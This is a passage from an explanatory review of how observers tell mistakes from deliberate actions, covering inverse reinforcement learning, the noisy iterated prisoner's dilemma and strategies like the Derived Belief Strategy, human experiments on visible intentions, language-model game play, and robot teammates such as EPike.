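In the model, people are tempted because they give extra weight to rewards that are close. A person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day comes. Someone who does not foresee this change of mind makes plans and then abandons them, while someone who does may take a long detour to avoid a doughnut shop, a sensible precaution that looks like a navigation error.

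Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the man's route without telling them anything else about him. They cited preferences or false beliefs more often than temptation. Another group considered the same route, but knew that he had accurate information and had seen him go to the cafe on two earlier occasions. With this background, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

In a further experiment, 50 people saw the man eat twice at the doughnut shop and once at the cafe, which he reached by a detour around the doughnut shop. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of participants thought he did. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from an even split, but it shows that people don't simply count choices.

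Further observations could separate the explanations of his lunch:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| He prefers the farther branch | He still goes there after learning that the nearer one is open |
| He thought the nearer branch was closed | He goes to the nearer one once he learns that it is open |
| He gave in to temptation | He goes to the cafe when his route does not pass the doughnuts, or when he has to order in advance |
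| He took a wrong turn | He turns back, and does not make the same turn next time |

Each observation changes one thing that matters under only one explanation. Watching him walk the same route every day would help only with the last row. Similarly, a second entry in the concert game would count against a slip, unless whatever caused the first slip has persisted.

### How much behaviour can reveal

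Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from behaviour. Even knowing everything an agent does in every situation is not enough to determine its preferences, beliefs and patience. By their count, these amount to 211 unknown quantities in a problem with ten situations and two actions, but the agent's behaviour supplies only 10 numbers.

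Researchers therefore have to start from something they already know or assume about the agent. One study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, then used where they aimed to infer their beliefs about their chances. If researchers instead know an agent's beliefs, they can infer its preferences by watching it in two settings where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

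Those methods assume that the agent pursues its goals rationally, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For every policy and every reward function, there is some planner that connects them. Three descriptions of Ann would fit anything she does:

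- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's actions does not reliably identify what the agent wants. If an explanation says that Ann wants R and plans in a certain way, reversing both her wants and her planning gives another that is almost as simple and fits her actions equally well. They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than some others that fit, because it has to record the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account of their planning would have to include this difference.

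Watching Ann in more situations does not solve the problem either, since all three descriptions fit her behaviour in every situation and so predict the same next move. This matters most to someone who wants to help Ann get what she wants, or to decide whether to blame her. Bob only needs to know which concert she will choose. But because he has seen only one action rather than her whole policy, he too has to assume something about how she turns wants into actions to predict the rest.

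People often agree about who made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, although they also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming everyone is rational can lead to worse conclusions about what people want than ignoring their behaviour altogether. However, an observer who correctly models people's biases can get extra information about their goals from irrational behaviour.

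Another option is to look at how the agent reached its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. She wants the money if her decision procedure uses only the cards, and wants to lose if it uses only his behaviour. The observer still has to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

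### Separating explanations in language models

Researchers can inspect the internal workings of an AI system, but they have less other information to help them interpret its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* contrasts language models, whose goals and beliefs are both uncertain, with dogs, which we know want food. Knowing this lets us infer from a dog's actions where it thinks the food is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that differences between an agent's picture of the world and its real surroundings limit what anyone can learn about its goals from its behaviour.

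In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate false beliefs, unsuitable preferences and failures to act on either. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a small maze in which it had to pick up a key and unlock a door. They estimated its beliefs by training classifiers on its internal activity and by asking it questions about the maze, and they estimated its preferences from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses, according to its own estimated beliefs and preferences, when it does not take the best action.

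Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. Its estimated beliefs about its position did not become more accurate, so they do not explain the improvement. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They also tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned. It switched from a best action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these switches all its answers about the current state of the maze remained correct.

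It would be wrong to explain all these errors by false beliefs, and telling the model where the walls are would not prevent them. It is harder to say whether they were slips or planning errors. The estimated preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's choices among four directions in held-out test situations, so part of the gap may come from errors in the estimate.

The model's written reasoning was better evidence of what it would do. When the researchers paired one maze position with reasoning from another, the model usually favoured the action that matched the borrowed reasoning. But when the model stated a decision in its reasoning, it had almost always settled on the action earlier, typically by about 500 tokens (the short pieces of text it writes one at a time), so an observer who waits for that statement will be late.

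Okcu and colleagues studied why a model makes errors, so their work doesn't show how well a language model can judge whether another agent's action was a mistake. Animations like those of Alanqary and colleagues would be a good test of this, because the designers built a particular kind of mistake into many of them. Researchers could give a language model the same sequences of moves and ask what the agent wants, whether its last move was part of its plan, and what it will do next.

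## Keeping cooperation going when actions sometimes misfire

Bob has to interpret Ann's entry only once. When two agents interact repeatedly, one may misinterpret the other's accident and respond in a way that the other misinterprets in turn, so the accident can harm both long after it happened.

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, use these payoffs, with Ann's first:

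| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Playing many rounds gives them a reason to cooperate, since a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

In the noisy iterated prisoner's dilemma, each move has a known chance, called the noise level, of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended. The altered move counts towards the scores. The other player sees the altered move but not the intended one, and nobody tells the first player that the move misfired.

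Au and Nau (2006) point out in *Is it Accidental or Intentional* that players can remember the same round differently when a move misfires. If Ann tries to cooperate and her move comes out as a defection, Bob remembers a defection that she doesn't know about. When he retaliates, his defection seems unprovoked to her.

### How one accident starts a feud

Without noise, two tit-for-tat players, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, cooperate in every round and get 3 each time. Suppose that Ann's move misfires in round 5:

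| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cooperates | Defects by accident | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Bob | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

In round 6, Bob copies Ann's accidental defection while she copies his cooperation. In round 7 they swap roles, and they keep alternating until another accident interrupts the pattern. Meanwhile, each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. If the next accident turns a defection into cooperation, both go back to cooperating. If it turns cooperation into a defection, both keep defecting and get 1 per round.

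To find the long-run average, follow a single move through the game. Bob copies Ann's move, Ann copies his copy, and so on, and noise flips each move with probability ε. The chance that the nth move in this chain is cooperative is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ],

which approaches 1/2 as n grows. Another chain starts with Bob's first move, and the two chains never affect each other. In the long run, the players therefore behave like two people tossing coins. All four outcomes are equally likely, and each player averages

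(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Less noise only delays the fall in cooperation. At a noise level of 10 per cent, the chance of cooperation falls to about 55 per cent by the tenth round, and at 1 per cent it takes about 110 rounds to fall that far. Two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points per round at 10 per cent noise. Accidents therefore account for only 0.11 of the 0.75 points that tit-for-tat players lose per round, and retaliation accounts for the rest.

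Tit-for-tat can still do well if errors are rare. Au and Nau recount that it came first when Robert Axelrod reran his first computer tournament with a 1 per cent chance that players would misperceive a move. It came sixth out of 21 in a rerun of his second tournament with a 10 per cent chance of misperception.

### Forgiving without judging intent

One way to stop a feud is to ignore some defections. A player using generous tit-for-tat copies cooperation but forgives each defection with a fixed probability g, whatever caused it. If p is the long-run chance that each of two such players cooperates, then at 10 per cent noise

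p = 0.1 + 0.8 × [p + g(1 − p)],

and each player averages 1 + 3p − p² per round. The table compares different values of g:

| Defections forgiven | Average for two such players | Does an occasional deliberate defection pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | No |
| 10% | 2.52 | No |
| 25% | 2.69 | No, but only just |
| 50% | 2.81 | Yes |
| All | 2.89 | Yes |

The last column assumes that Bob's partner, Ann, would otherwise always try to cooperate. Without noise, a deliberate defection earns her 5 instead of 3. In the next round Bob retaliates with probability 1 − g, and she then gets 0 instead of 3. She gains overall if the extra 2 is more than her expected loss of 3(1 − g), so Bob can safely forgive up to a third of defections. At 10 per cent noise the limit falls to about 26 per cent, because some of his retaliations misfire too.

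Tit-for-two-tats is more lenient, since a player using it retaliates only after two defections in a row. A single accidental defection can't set off a cycle of retaliation, but a partner can defect every other round without being punished. Without noise, that partner averages 4 points per round and the lenient player 1.5. In Axelrod's second tournament, the program Tester, which could defect in this way, beat tit-for-two-tats.

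In contrite tit-for-tat, if Ann knows that her move misfired, she accepts Bob's retaliation and keeps cooperating, which ends the quarrel. Each of them gains 2 points in one round and loses 3 in the other, so each ends up only 1 point worse off. However, Ann's contrition doesn't end quarrels that Bob's accidents start. It also requires her to know that her move misfired, which players in Au and Nau's version of the game never find out.

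Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, is to cooperate after any round in which both players made the same move and defect otherwise. After one accident, two players who follow it both defect once and then both cooperate again. Its weakness is that a player who follows it cooperates every second round with someone who always defects.

None of these rules requires a player to judge why the other defected. A fishing crew using generous tit-for-tat would forgive poachers just as often as it forgave a boat with a broken engine.

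### Learning a partner's rules and waiting for evidence

Au and Nau wanted a program that would forgive accidents but respond to deliberate changes. A British officer's story from the First World War inspired them. During an informal truce, a salvo landed near the British trenches, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

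Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, also compares a surprising action with past behaviour, but without any communication. It works in four steps:

1. Learn rules. The program records what the other player does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. It starts from the assumption that the other player uses tit-for-tat. If the other player has made the same move several times running after the same outcome (three times in Au and Nau's illustration), the program adopts a firm rule, such as "after we both cooperate, she cooperates". Where there is no firm rule, it estimates a probability, with more weight on recent rounds.
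2. Flag violations. If the other player breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule but starts counting violations. The count for that rule returns to zero as soon as she follows it again.
3. Tolerate them for now. While it counts, the program acts as if the rule still held. It looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the move with the highest expected total. Against a tit-for-tat player, this means cooperating whatever has just happened.
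4. Revise. In the best version, if the count for a rule goes above four, the program treats the violations as a real change of behaviour and learns new rules. Until the other player contradicts the old ones too, it still uses them to choose moves, so that its own behaviour does not change abruptly.

Using the plausibility ranks described earlier, the program treats a change of behaviour as less plausible than four slips but more plausible than five.

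One reason to wait this long is that accidents cluster more often than people might expect. In a game of 200 rounds with 10 per cent noise, a player has an 84 per cent chance of having accidents in two consecutive rounds at some point, and a 16 per cent chance of having three in a row. Such clusters can mislead a program that only averages recent behaviour. One program of this kind, which Au and Nau entered in the same tournament as the Derived Belief Strategy, came about 30th in three of the five runs and about 70th in the other two.

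Tolerance also helps when the program's own move misfires. A tit-for-tat partner then retaliates, which looks to the program like an unprovoked defection. The program ignores it and keeps cooperating, so the partner returns to cooperation. This has the same effect as contrition, although the program has no record of its own mistake.

### The 2005 tournament

The 2005 tournament for noisy games had 165 entrants, a noise level of 10 per cent and five runs, with 200 rounds per game. Au and Nau entered nine versions of the Derived Belief Strategy, of which the best came third and seven finished in the top ten. The two programs above it each belonged to a team of 20, in which the other 19 played to raise the leader's score at the expense of their own. Across all their members, the two teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7 points per game, well below the Derived Belief Strategy.

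Four other scores help to show what judging the other player's behaviour added:

| Program | How it treats a defection | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy, best version | Waits to see whether behaviour has changed | 408.0 |
| Au and Nau's best improved tit-for-tat | Forgives by a more elaborate policy, without a model of the other player | 397.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Forgives unless there are two in a row | 388.4 |
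| Tit-for-tat | Retaliates at once | 388.2 |

Better forgiveness added about 9 points to tit-for-tat's score, and modelling the other player added another 11. These gains are modest, but the Derived Belief Strategy achieved them in the way its designers intended. Against programs outside the three teams that used such sacrifices, both players cooperated in 54 per cent of its rounds, compared with 55 per cent for tit-for-two-tats and 33 per cent for tit-for-tat. It cooperated while the other player defected in only 15 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent for both of the other strategies.

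The ranking also depended on which programs took part. Au and Nau entered 20 of their own, and most versions of the Derived Belief Strategy cooperated with one another, which must have helped all of them.

The program works best against players who are mostly predictable. Suppose the other player tosses a coin for every move. A quarter of the time, the player's moves after three occurrences of the same outcome will match by chance, and the program will adopt a rule that doesn't exist. The coin will keep producing moves that fit this false rule, and each one resets the violation count to zero. On average, the same situation would have to occur another 62 times before the coin broke the rule five times in a row. In a game of 200 rounds, the program may therefore mistake the random moves for noise until the end. Au and Nau acknowledge that the program relies on predictable behaviour, but they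 do not report its tournament score against the random program.

### When people can see what the other intended

Players would not have to infer intentions if they could see them directly. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested how people use that information. At Harvard, 338 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3 or 8, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the noisy versions, the computer reversed one move in eight.

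Some participants saw only what their partner had done. Others also saw what the partner had chosen before the computer intervened. These are the shares of cooperative choices in the last four games of each session:

| | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 49% | 78% |
| Noise, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Noise, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |

When people could see intentions, noise did little or no harm to cooperation. This agrees with the theory, in which players who can see intentions can get the best equilibrium payoffs by ignoring outcomes. When intentions are hidden and cooperation gives the partner only 3, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

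The most direct evidence comes from rounds in which the computer had reversed the partner's choice. In 82 per cent of these rounds, the participant's next choice matched what the partner had intended. Rand and colleagues estimated that strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77 per cent of those people used when the partner gained 3, and 69 per cent when the partner gained 8.

The others departed from this pattern in two ways. When cooperation was worth little, about 15 per cent of people were punitive, treating an accidental defection like a deliberate one. When it was worth a lot, about 19 per cent were tolerant, forgiving a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that punitive players may have disliked falling behind, or may have feared that their partner, expecting them to misread the accident, would start defecting. The experiment could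 not separate these explanations.

It also suggests that part of what looks like generosity may be doubt about what the other player meant. When intentions were hidden, 81 per cent of the cooperative strategies let at least one defection pass if the partner gained 8, compared with 59 per cent when intentions were visible.

The way an error is described also affects how people judge it. In an online follow-up with 96 people, Rand and colleagues described the same random process to some as a computer changing a player's choice, and to others as a player choosing between two lotteries. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the bad outcome as less intentional under the first description (2.27) than under the second (3.33). The probabilities were the same, but the first description let people blame the computer instead of the player.

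Participants in the main experiment were told what their partners had intended, so it measured how people respond to intentions, not how well they infer them. Inferring an intention is much harder when the partner wants to hide it.

### Defection disguised as accident

If Bob forgives Ann's defection, she keeps the 2 points she gained and he doesn't recover the 3 he lost. She can exploit this by occasionally defecting on purpose and letting him attribute it to noise.

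Suppose that she defects deliberately in a random 5 per cent of rounds and tries to cooperate in the rest. At 10 per cent noise, Bob sees her defect with probability

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Over 200 rounds, Bob should expect to see 28 defections instead of the 20 that noise alone would produce. The number of accidents has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2, so 28 is less than two standard deviations above the average for an honest partner. If Bob cooperates each time, Ann gains 16 points from the eight extra defections and he loses 24.

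He could treat anyone who reaches 28 defections as a cheat. That would catch only about half of the people who cheat like Ann, and about 4 per cent of honest partners would reach 28 by bad luck. If he initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she was this kind of cheat, by Bayes' rule exactly 28 defections should raise it to about 36 per cent. More rounds would help, but slowly. The expected excess of defections reaches two standard deviations after 225 rounds and three after about 500.

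The Derived Belief Strategy is especially vulnerable to scattered cheating. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation, and they acknowledge that their program cannot distinguish these defections from noise. This is because the violation count returns to zero each time the hypocrite cooperates again, so isolated defections never add up. The program can detect a lasting change in behaviour, but not a steady low rate of cheating. A running total for the whole game would help, although even that would need hundreds of rounds to expose someone like Ann.

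Timing can expose a cheat sooner. In the standard game every round has the same payoffs, so Ann loses nothing by cheating at random times. But a poacher has little reason to fish on a bad day. If the first crew's boat drifts into the spawning ground only when the fish are plentiful, a few incidents may be enough to show that the crew is doing it on purpose, because engines don't fail more often on good fishing days.

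### Why a believed accident may still need punishing

Suppose that everyone plans to cooperate and everyone knows it. If Ann defects, Bob can then be sure it was an accident. But if he always forgives her for that reason, she can defect deliberately whenever she likes, because he will regard that as an accident too. So Bob is justified in believing that Ann's defections are accidents only if he retaliates against them anyway.

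How Bob should interpret a defection is therefore a separate question from how he should respond to it. The table for generous tit-for-tat shows that at 10 per cent noise, he can forgive only about a quarter of defections before the other player would gain by defecting deliberately. He has to retaliate against the rest even if he believes that none of them was deliberate.

Deterrence lowers the average payoff. Two players who forgive a quarter of defections average 2.69 per round, compared with 2.89 for two who forgive everything and never exploit that forgiveness. The first pair give up 0.20 per round so that they don't have to trust each other completely. Economists study such problems as games with imperfect monitoring, in which players see only unreliable signals of one another's actions.

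This argument does not apply to the punitive players in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. Those players could see their partners' intentions, so they could have deterred deliberate defection without punishing mistakes.

Punishment can also be a fine instead of retaliation. The two fishing crews could agree that any boat found in the spawning ground owes the other crew a fixed sum, whether or not its engine failed. If the sum is larger than the value of a night's poaching, it deters poachers without anyone having to establish why a boat was there. It also gives honest crews a reason to maintain their engines. With a fine, neither crew has to damage the spawning ground to punish the other.

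### Forgiving in proportion to trust

Tit-for-tat players retaliate at once, and generous ones forgive at a fixed rate. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent whose willingness to forgive depends on what it has already learned about its partner. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

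where B is the probability it gives to the partner being the same kind of agent. If it can pay 1 to give the partner 3, it does so when 3B is more than 1, that is, when B is above 1/3.

After each action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update B, the probability that the other agent is a reciprocator, allowing for a known rate of errors. Suppose that Bob is a reciprocator, that Ann is either a reciprocator or completely selfish, and that noise reverses 10 per cent of moves. Ann then refuses to give when a reciprocator would have given. If B was 50 per cent, it falls to 10 per cent and Bob stops giving. If B was 99 per cent, it falls only to 92 per cent, and Bob keeps giving because the refusal was probably an accident. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance people attach to first impressions.

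The agent also considers what its partner has reason to believe about it. If Bob has just refused to give, Ann's refusal may be a justified response rather than a sign of selfishness. To judge this, Bob must estimate what Ann thinks of him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simplify the problem by having the players assume that they have all seen the same events and will draw the same conclusions from them.

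The Bayesian Reciprocator competed in simulated populations of ten players, in which more successful types gradually replaced less successful ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fixed cooperative rules, including generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, broke down once more than 10 per cent of actions went wrong. The Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at two to three times that rate. It was more sensitive to errors of perception than to errors of action, because misperception undermines the assumption that everybody has seen the same events. In a version where players met only once but could watch everyone else, selfish players took over once the rate of misperception reached 7.5 per cent.

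These simulations show that weighing accident against intent can benefit agents, but the agents already knew the error rate and had a list of the types of player they might meet. If the list leaves out occasional cheats, such an agent could be easy to exploit. In the example, each cooperative move by Ann multiplies the odds that she is a reciprocator by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. If she defects in only 14 per cent of rounds, Bob will remain almost certain that she is a reciprocator, and the more certain he is, the more readily he forgives her.

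### Language-model agents under noise

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested strategies written by two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead of asking the models for one move at a time, they asked for complete strategies that were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and had GPT-4o turn these into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used here, with and without 10 per cent noise. Cooperative strategies averaged these scores against each other:

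| How the researchers asked | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, noise | Claude, no noise | Claude, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the game | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Began with a real-world scenario, such as trade talks | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o's strategies did about as well under noise as generous tit-for-tat players who forgive between 10 and 25 per cent of defections. In the first two rows, Claude's strategies did worse than two ordinary tit-for-tat players, who would average 2.25 against each other. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. This may partly explain the low scores, because accidents make the totals diverge even when both players intend to cooperate.

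Claude's scores improved when Willis and colleagues began with a scenario. They suggest that the scenario helped Claude better understand that an aggressive move might be accidental. But its aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies performed almost identically under this prompt, so the scenario may just have led Claude to write more forgiving strategies of all three kinds.

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players in which successful strategies spread. When the populations started with equal numbers of each kind of strategy, noise usually made aggressive strategies more likely to take over. For Claude, the share of aggressive takeovers rose from 4 to 15 per cent with the plain description and from 16 to 37 per cent with self-criticism. They propose that noise can mask aggression, because a player who sees a defection can no longer be sure that it was an attempt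 at exploitation. But noise also narrowed the differences in score between the strategies, so a larger role for luck could also explain the increase. Luck alone would let aggressive strategies win a third of the time.

When models choose their moves round by round, they can introduce noise of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures how often models depart from the simple strategy that their play most resembles, and finds rates of about 7 to 21 per cent per round. Even at the lowest error rate, two tit-for-tat players would each have only about a 60 per cent chance of cooperating by the tenth round. But some of these departures may not be errors, since a model could be following a more complicated rule.

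Studies differ on how forgiving language models are. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended not to forgive even a single defection. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes more generous behaviour in games against 240 established strategies, and found that models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. A quick response suggests that a model tracks its partner's behaviour, but not that it can tell a real change from a run of accidents.

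A model that keeps cooperating after its partner defects by accident may have inferred that the partner meant well, or it may forgive most defections whatever their cause. It is often impossible to tell which from its moves alone. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on simulated games between simple strategies, some with 5 per cent noise, and used it to identify which strategy a language model's play resembled. They call this strategy a "behavioural intention", meaning a rule that links past rounds to the next move. But if nobody defects, a model that always cooperates makes the same moves as one that uses tit-for-tat, so accidental defections would help to tell them apart.

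Asking the model to explain itself is not enough either. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) found that what models said after a bad round did not always match their next move. Mistral Large 3, for example, apologised after its partner exploited it, but kept defecting even when the partner cooperated.

A better test would keep the partner's visible behaviour the same and change only what it implies about intent. Researchers could tell a model that the noise level is zero in one game and 10 per cent in another, then show it the same isolated defection in both. They could also move the defection from the second round to the fiftieth, after a long record of cooperation. An agent that infers intent should forgive more readily when noise is common and when its partner has a good record. Researchers could then reveal whether the partner had meant to defect, as in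 the experiment by Rand and colleagues, and a model that forgives without considering intent would cooperate either way.

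## How AI teammates act on the interpretation

In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to a surprise only by cooperating or defecting. A robot that works with a person usually has more options, because the two share a goal and can talk to each other.

Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, use the example of a robot and a person preparing a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the person takes coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass. Suppose the robot has brought the mug because it expects coffee, and the person then picks up the juice. The best response depends on why:

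| Why the person picked up the juice | What helps |
|---|---|
| They meant to take the coffee and slipped | Correct them, or wait if they are likely to notice |
| They now want juice | Adapt by swapping the mug for a glass |
| They think juice can go in the mug | Explain the rule |
| They know something the robot doesn't, such as that the coffee has run out | Ask, then adapt |

If the robot can't tell which explanation is true, it can ask, or it can wait for the person's next move. Someone who took the juice by mistake will probably put it back. But waiting is a poor choice if the person is about to pour the juice into the mug.

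Suppose the robot has narrowed the explanations down to a slip and a change of mind. The right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking would settle the matter, but the delay would reduce the value of the right response to 0.9. The robot should then ask unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of one explanation. A robot that can ask quickly therefore doesn't have to be very good at telling slips from choices. In the concert game, Bob could not consult Ann, and she had a motive to mislead him.

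*OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) offers robots a vocabulary for explaining unexpected actions. It is an ontology, a formal set of categories and rules that software can use to classify what it observes. It draws on Reason's distinction between slips, memory lapses, planning errors and deliberate violations. Under its rules, a deviation always contradicts what the robot expected from someone in that role, but the robot can't tell from this why the deviation happened. Ellis and colleagues leave that inference to other software, and describe telling errors from changes of goal as an active area of research. They also treat deviation and deception as mutually exclusive, so the ontology can't classify poachers who break an agreement and pretend that their engine failed as doing both.

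Some robots are built to assume that an unexpected action is deliberate. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. It steers towards junctions where the pedestrian's choice of route will reveal the most about where they are going. If they depart from the route the robot expected, it concludes that they have changed their destination and adjusts its help. This works well for people who have changed their minds, but if a pedestrian took a wrong turn and needed directions back, the robot would start guiding them somewhere else.

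A robot can make up for some misreadings by recovering quickly, but only if its first response does no lasting harm. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that tracks whether a person intends to cooperate with it. In a user study, people reported less physical stress with a version that could correct its misinterpretations than with one that could not. One participant described feeling unsafe when the robot wrongly detected an intention to cooperate and came towards them.

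### Planning when teammates disagree about what will work

The program Pike assumed that everyone on a team knows the same workable plans. Zhang and Williams dropped this assumption in Pike's successor, Epistemic Pike (EPike), which tracks what each agent believes about the plans and about the other agents' beliefs.

EPike uses a plausibility model in which each world contains a set of rules for the task. In the drink example, only one of the two worlds includes the rule about containers. The robot knows that the rule holds and that the person finds the world without it more plausible. The model includes the person's conditional beliefs, so the robot can predict what they would think if it explained the rule. If they trust the robot, they will rule out the world without the rule. The designer can also model a person who would not trust the robot.

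Each time someone acts, EPike updates the model and searches for its next move. It can take a physical action, explain a rule, announce an intention, ask a question or do nothing. The search samples many possible continuations, up to three physical actions ahead. To predict what the person will do, EPike considers which actions would work according to the person's beliefs. It then uses the robot's own beliefs to judge where those actions would lead. A continuation scores 0 if the task fails and 1 if it succeeds or is still going when the search stops. EPike penalizes communication by multiplying the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for an announced intention.

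Suppose nobody has moved yet and the person doesn't know the rule. The robot's main options then have these scores:

| Robot's first move | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | The person takes either drink, and the robot fetches the matching container |
| Explain the rule | 0.9 | Both choose correctly |
| Announce that the drink will be coffee | 0.85 | The person takes the coffee, and the robot fetches the mug |
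| Fetch the mug without speaking | 0.7 | The person may take the juice |

After the robot silently fetches the mug, the person sees nothing wrong with either drink. If the person moves next, the chance of success is 0.5. If the robot speaks first, it can still explain the rule, which raises the chance to 0.9. The search treats both as equally likely to act first, so the chance of success averages 0.7. The robot's best move is therefore to wait and adapt. If the task requires someone to fetch the container first, waiting no longer helps, and the robot should explain the rule.

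EPike also avoids surprising its teammates. It gives a score of 0 to any action of its own that would force a teammate to revise their beliefs unexpectedly. It therefore explains such an action first, so the teammate doesn't have to wonder whether the robot made a mistake.

When a person surprises the robot, however, EPike assumes the action was deliberate. In the model, agents act only if they believe the action is feasible, and everyone who sees an agent act learns that the agent believed this. Suppose the robot thinks the person probably knows the rule. It brings the mug, and the person picks up the juice. EPike removes every world in which the person knew the rule and concludes that they didn't. Someone who knew the rule but grabbed the wrong carton by mistake would get an explanation they don't need. If the model had included only worlds in which the person knew the rule, none would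 be left.

EPike cannot help the person undo a slip either. Its model records each action as a permanent addition, so the person cannot put the juice back, and the task has failed once the robot has fetched the mug and the person has taken the juice.

Zhang and Williams tested teams of two copies of EPike or two copies of a simplified version of Pike, with no human teammates. The tasks included preparing breakfast, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks in which the agents disagreed about up to three rules. On the random tasks, EPike always failed less often than Pike, and it succeeded more often if it had enough time to search. When EPike didn't succeed, it was mainly because it hadn't found a good action in time, so the agents stood still. Standing still may be better than acting rashly when preparing breakfast, but much less so in search and rescue.

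EPike's running time depended heavily on how many rules the agents disagreed about, and also rose with the size of the task. When the agents agreed on everything, its speed came closer to Pike's. The programs never picked up the wrong object by accident, so these tests don't show how EPike handles slips.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, considers teams whose members may be unable to see each other's actions. MIT describes a later assistant, by Zhang, Williams and three colleagues, that reasons with probabilities and limits the risk of its decisions. A designer could account for slips in such a system by assigning them a probability. But the assistant infers beliefs from a set of possibilities that its designers supply, so it can't find an explanation they left out. The researchers hope to use machine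 learning to generate new possibilities.

An action that looks like an error may reflect a different attitude to risk. A teammate who takes a long detour could be lost, or could be avoiding a small chance of disaster. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found in simulations that an agent coordinated better when it estimated its partner's attitude to risk than when it assumed the partner was rational.

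### Telling the person or changing the situation

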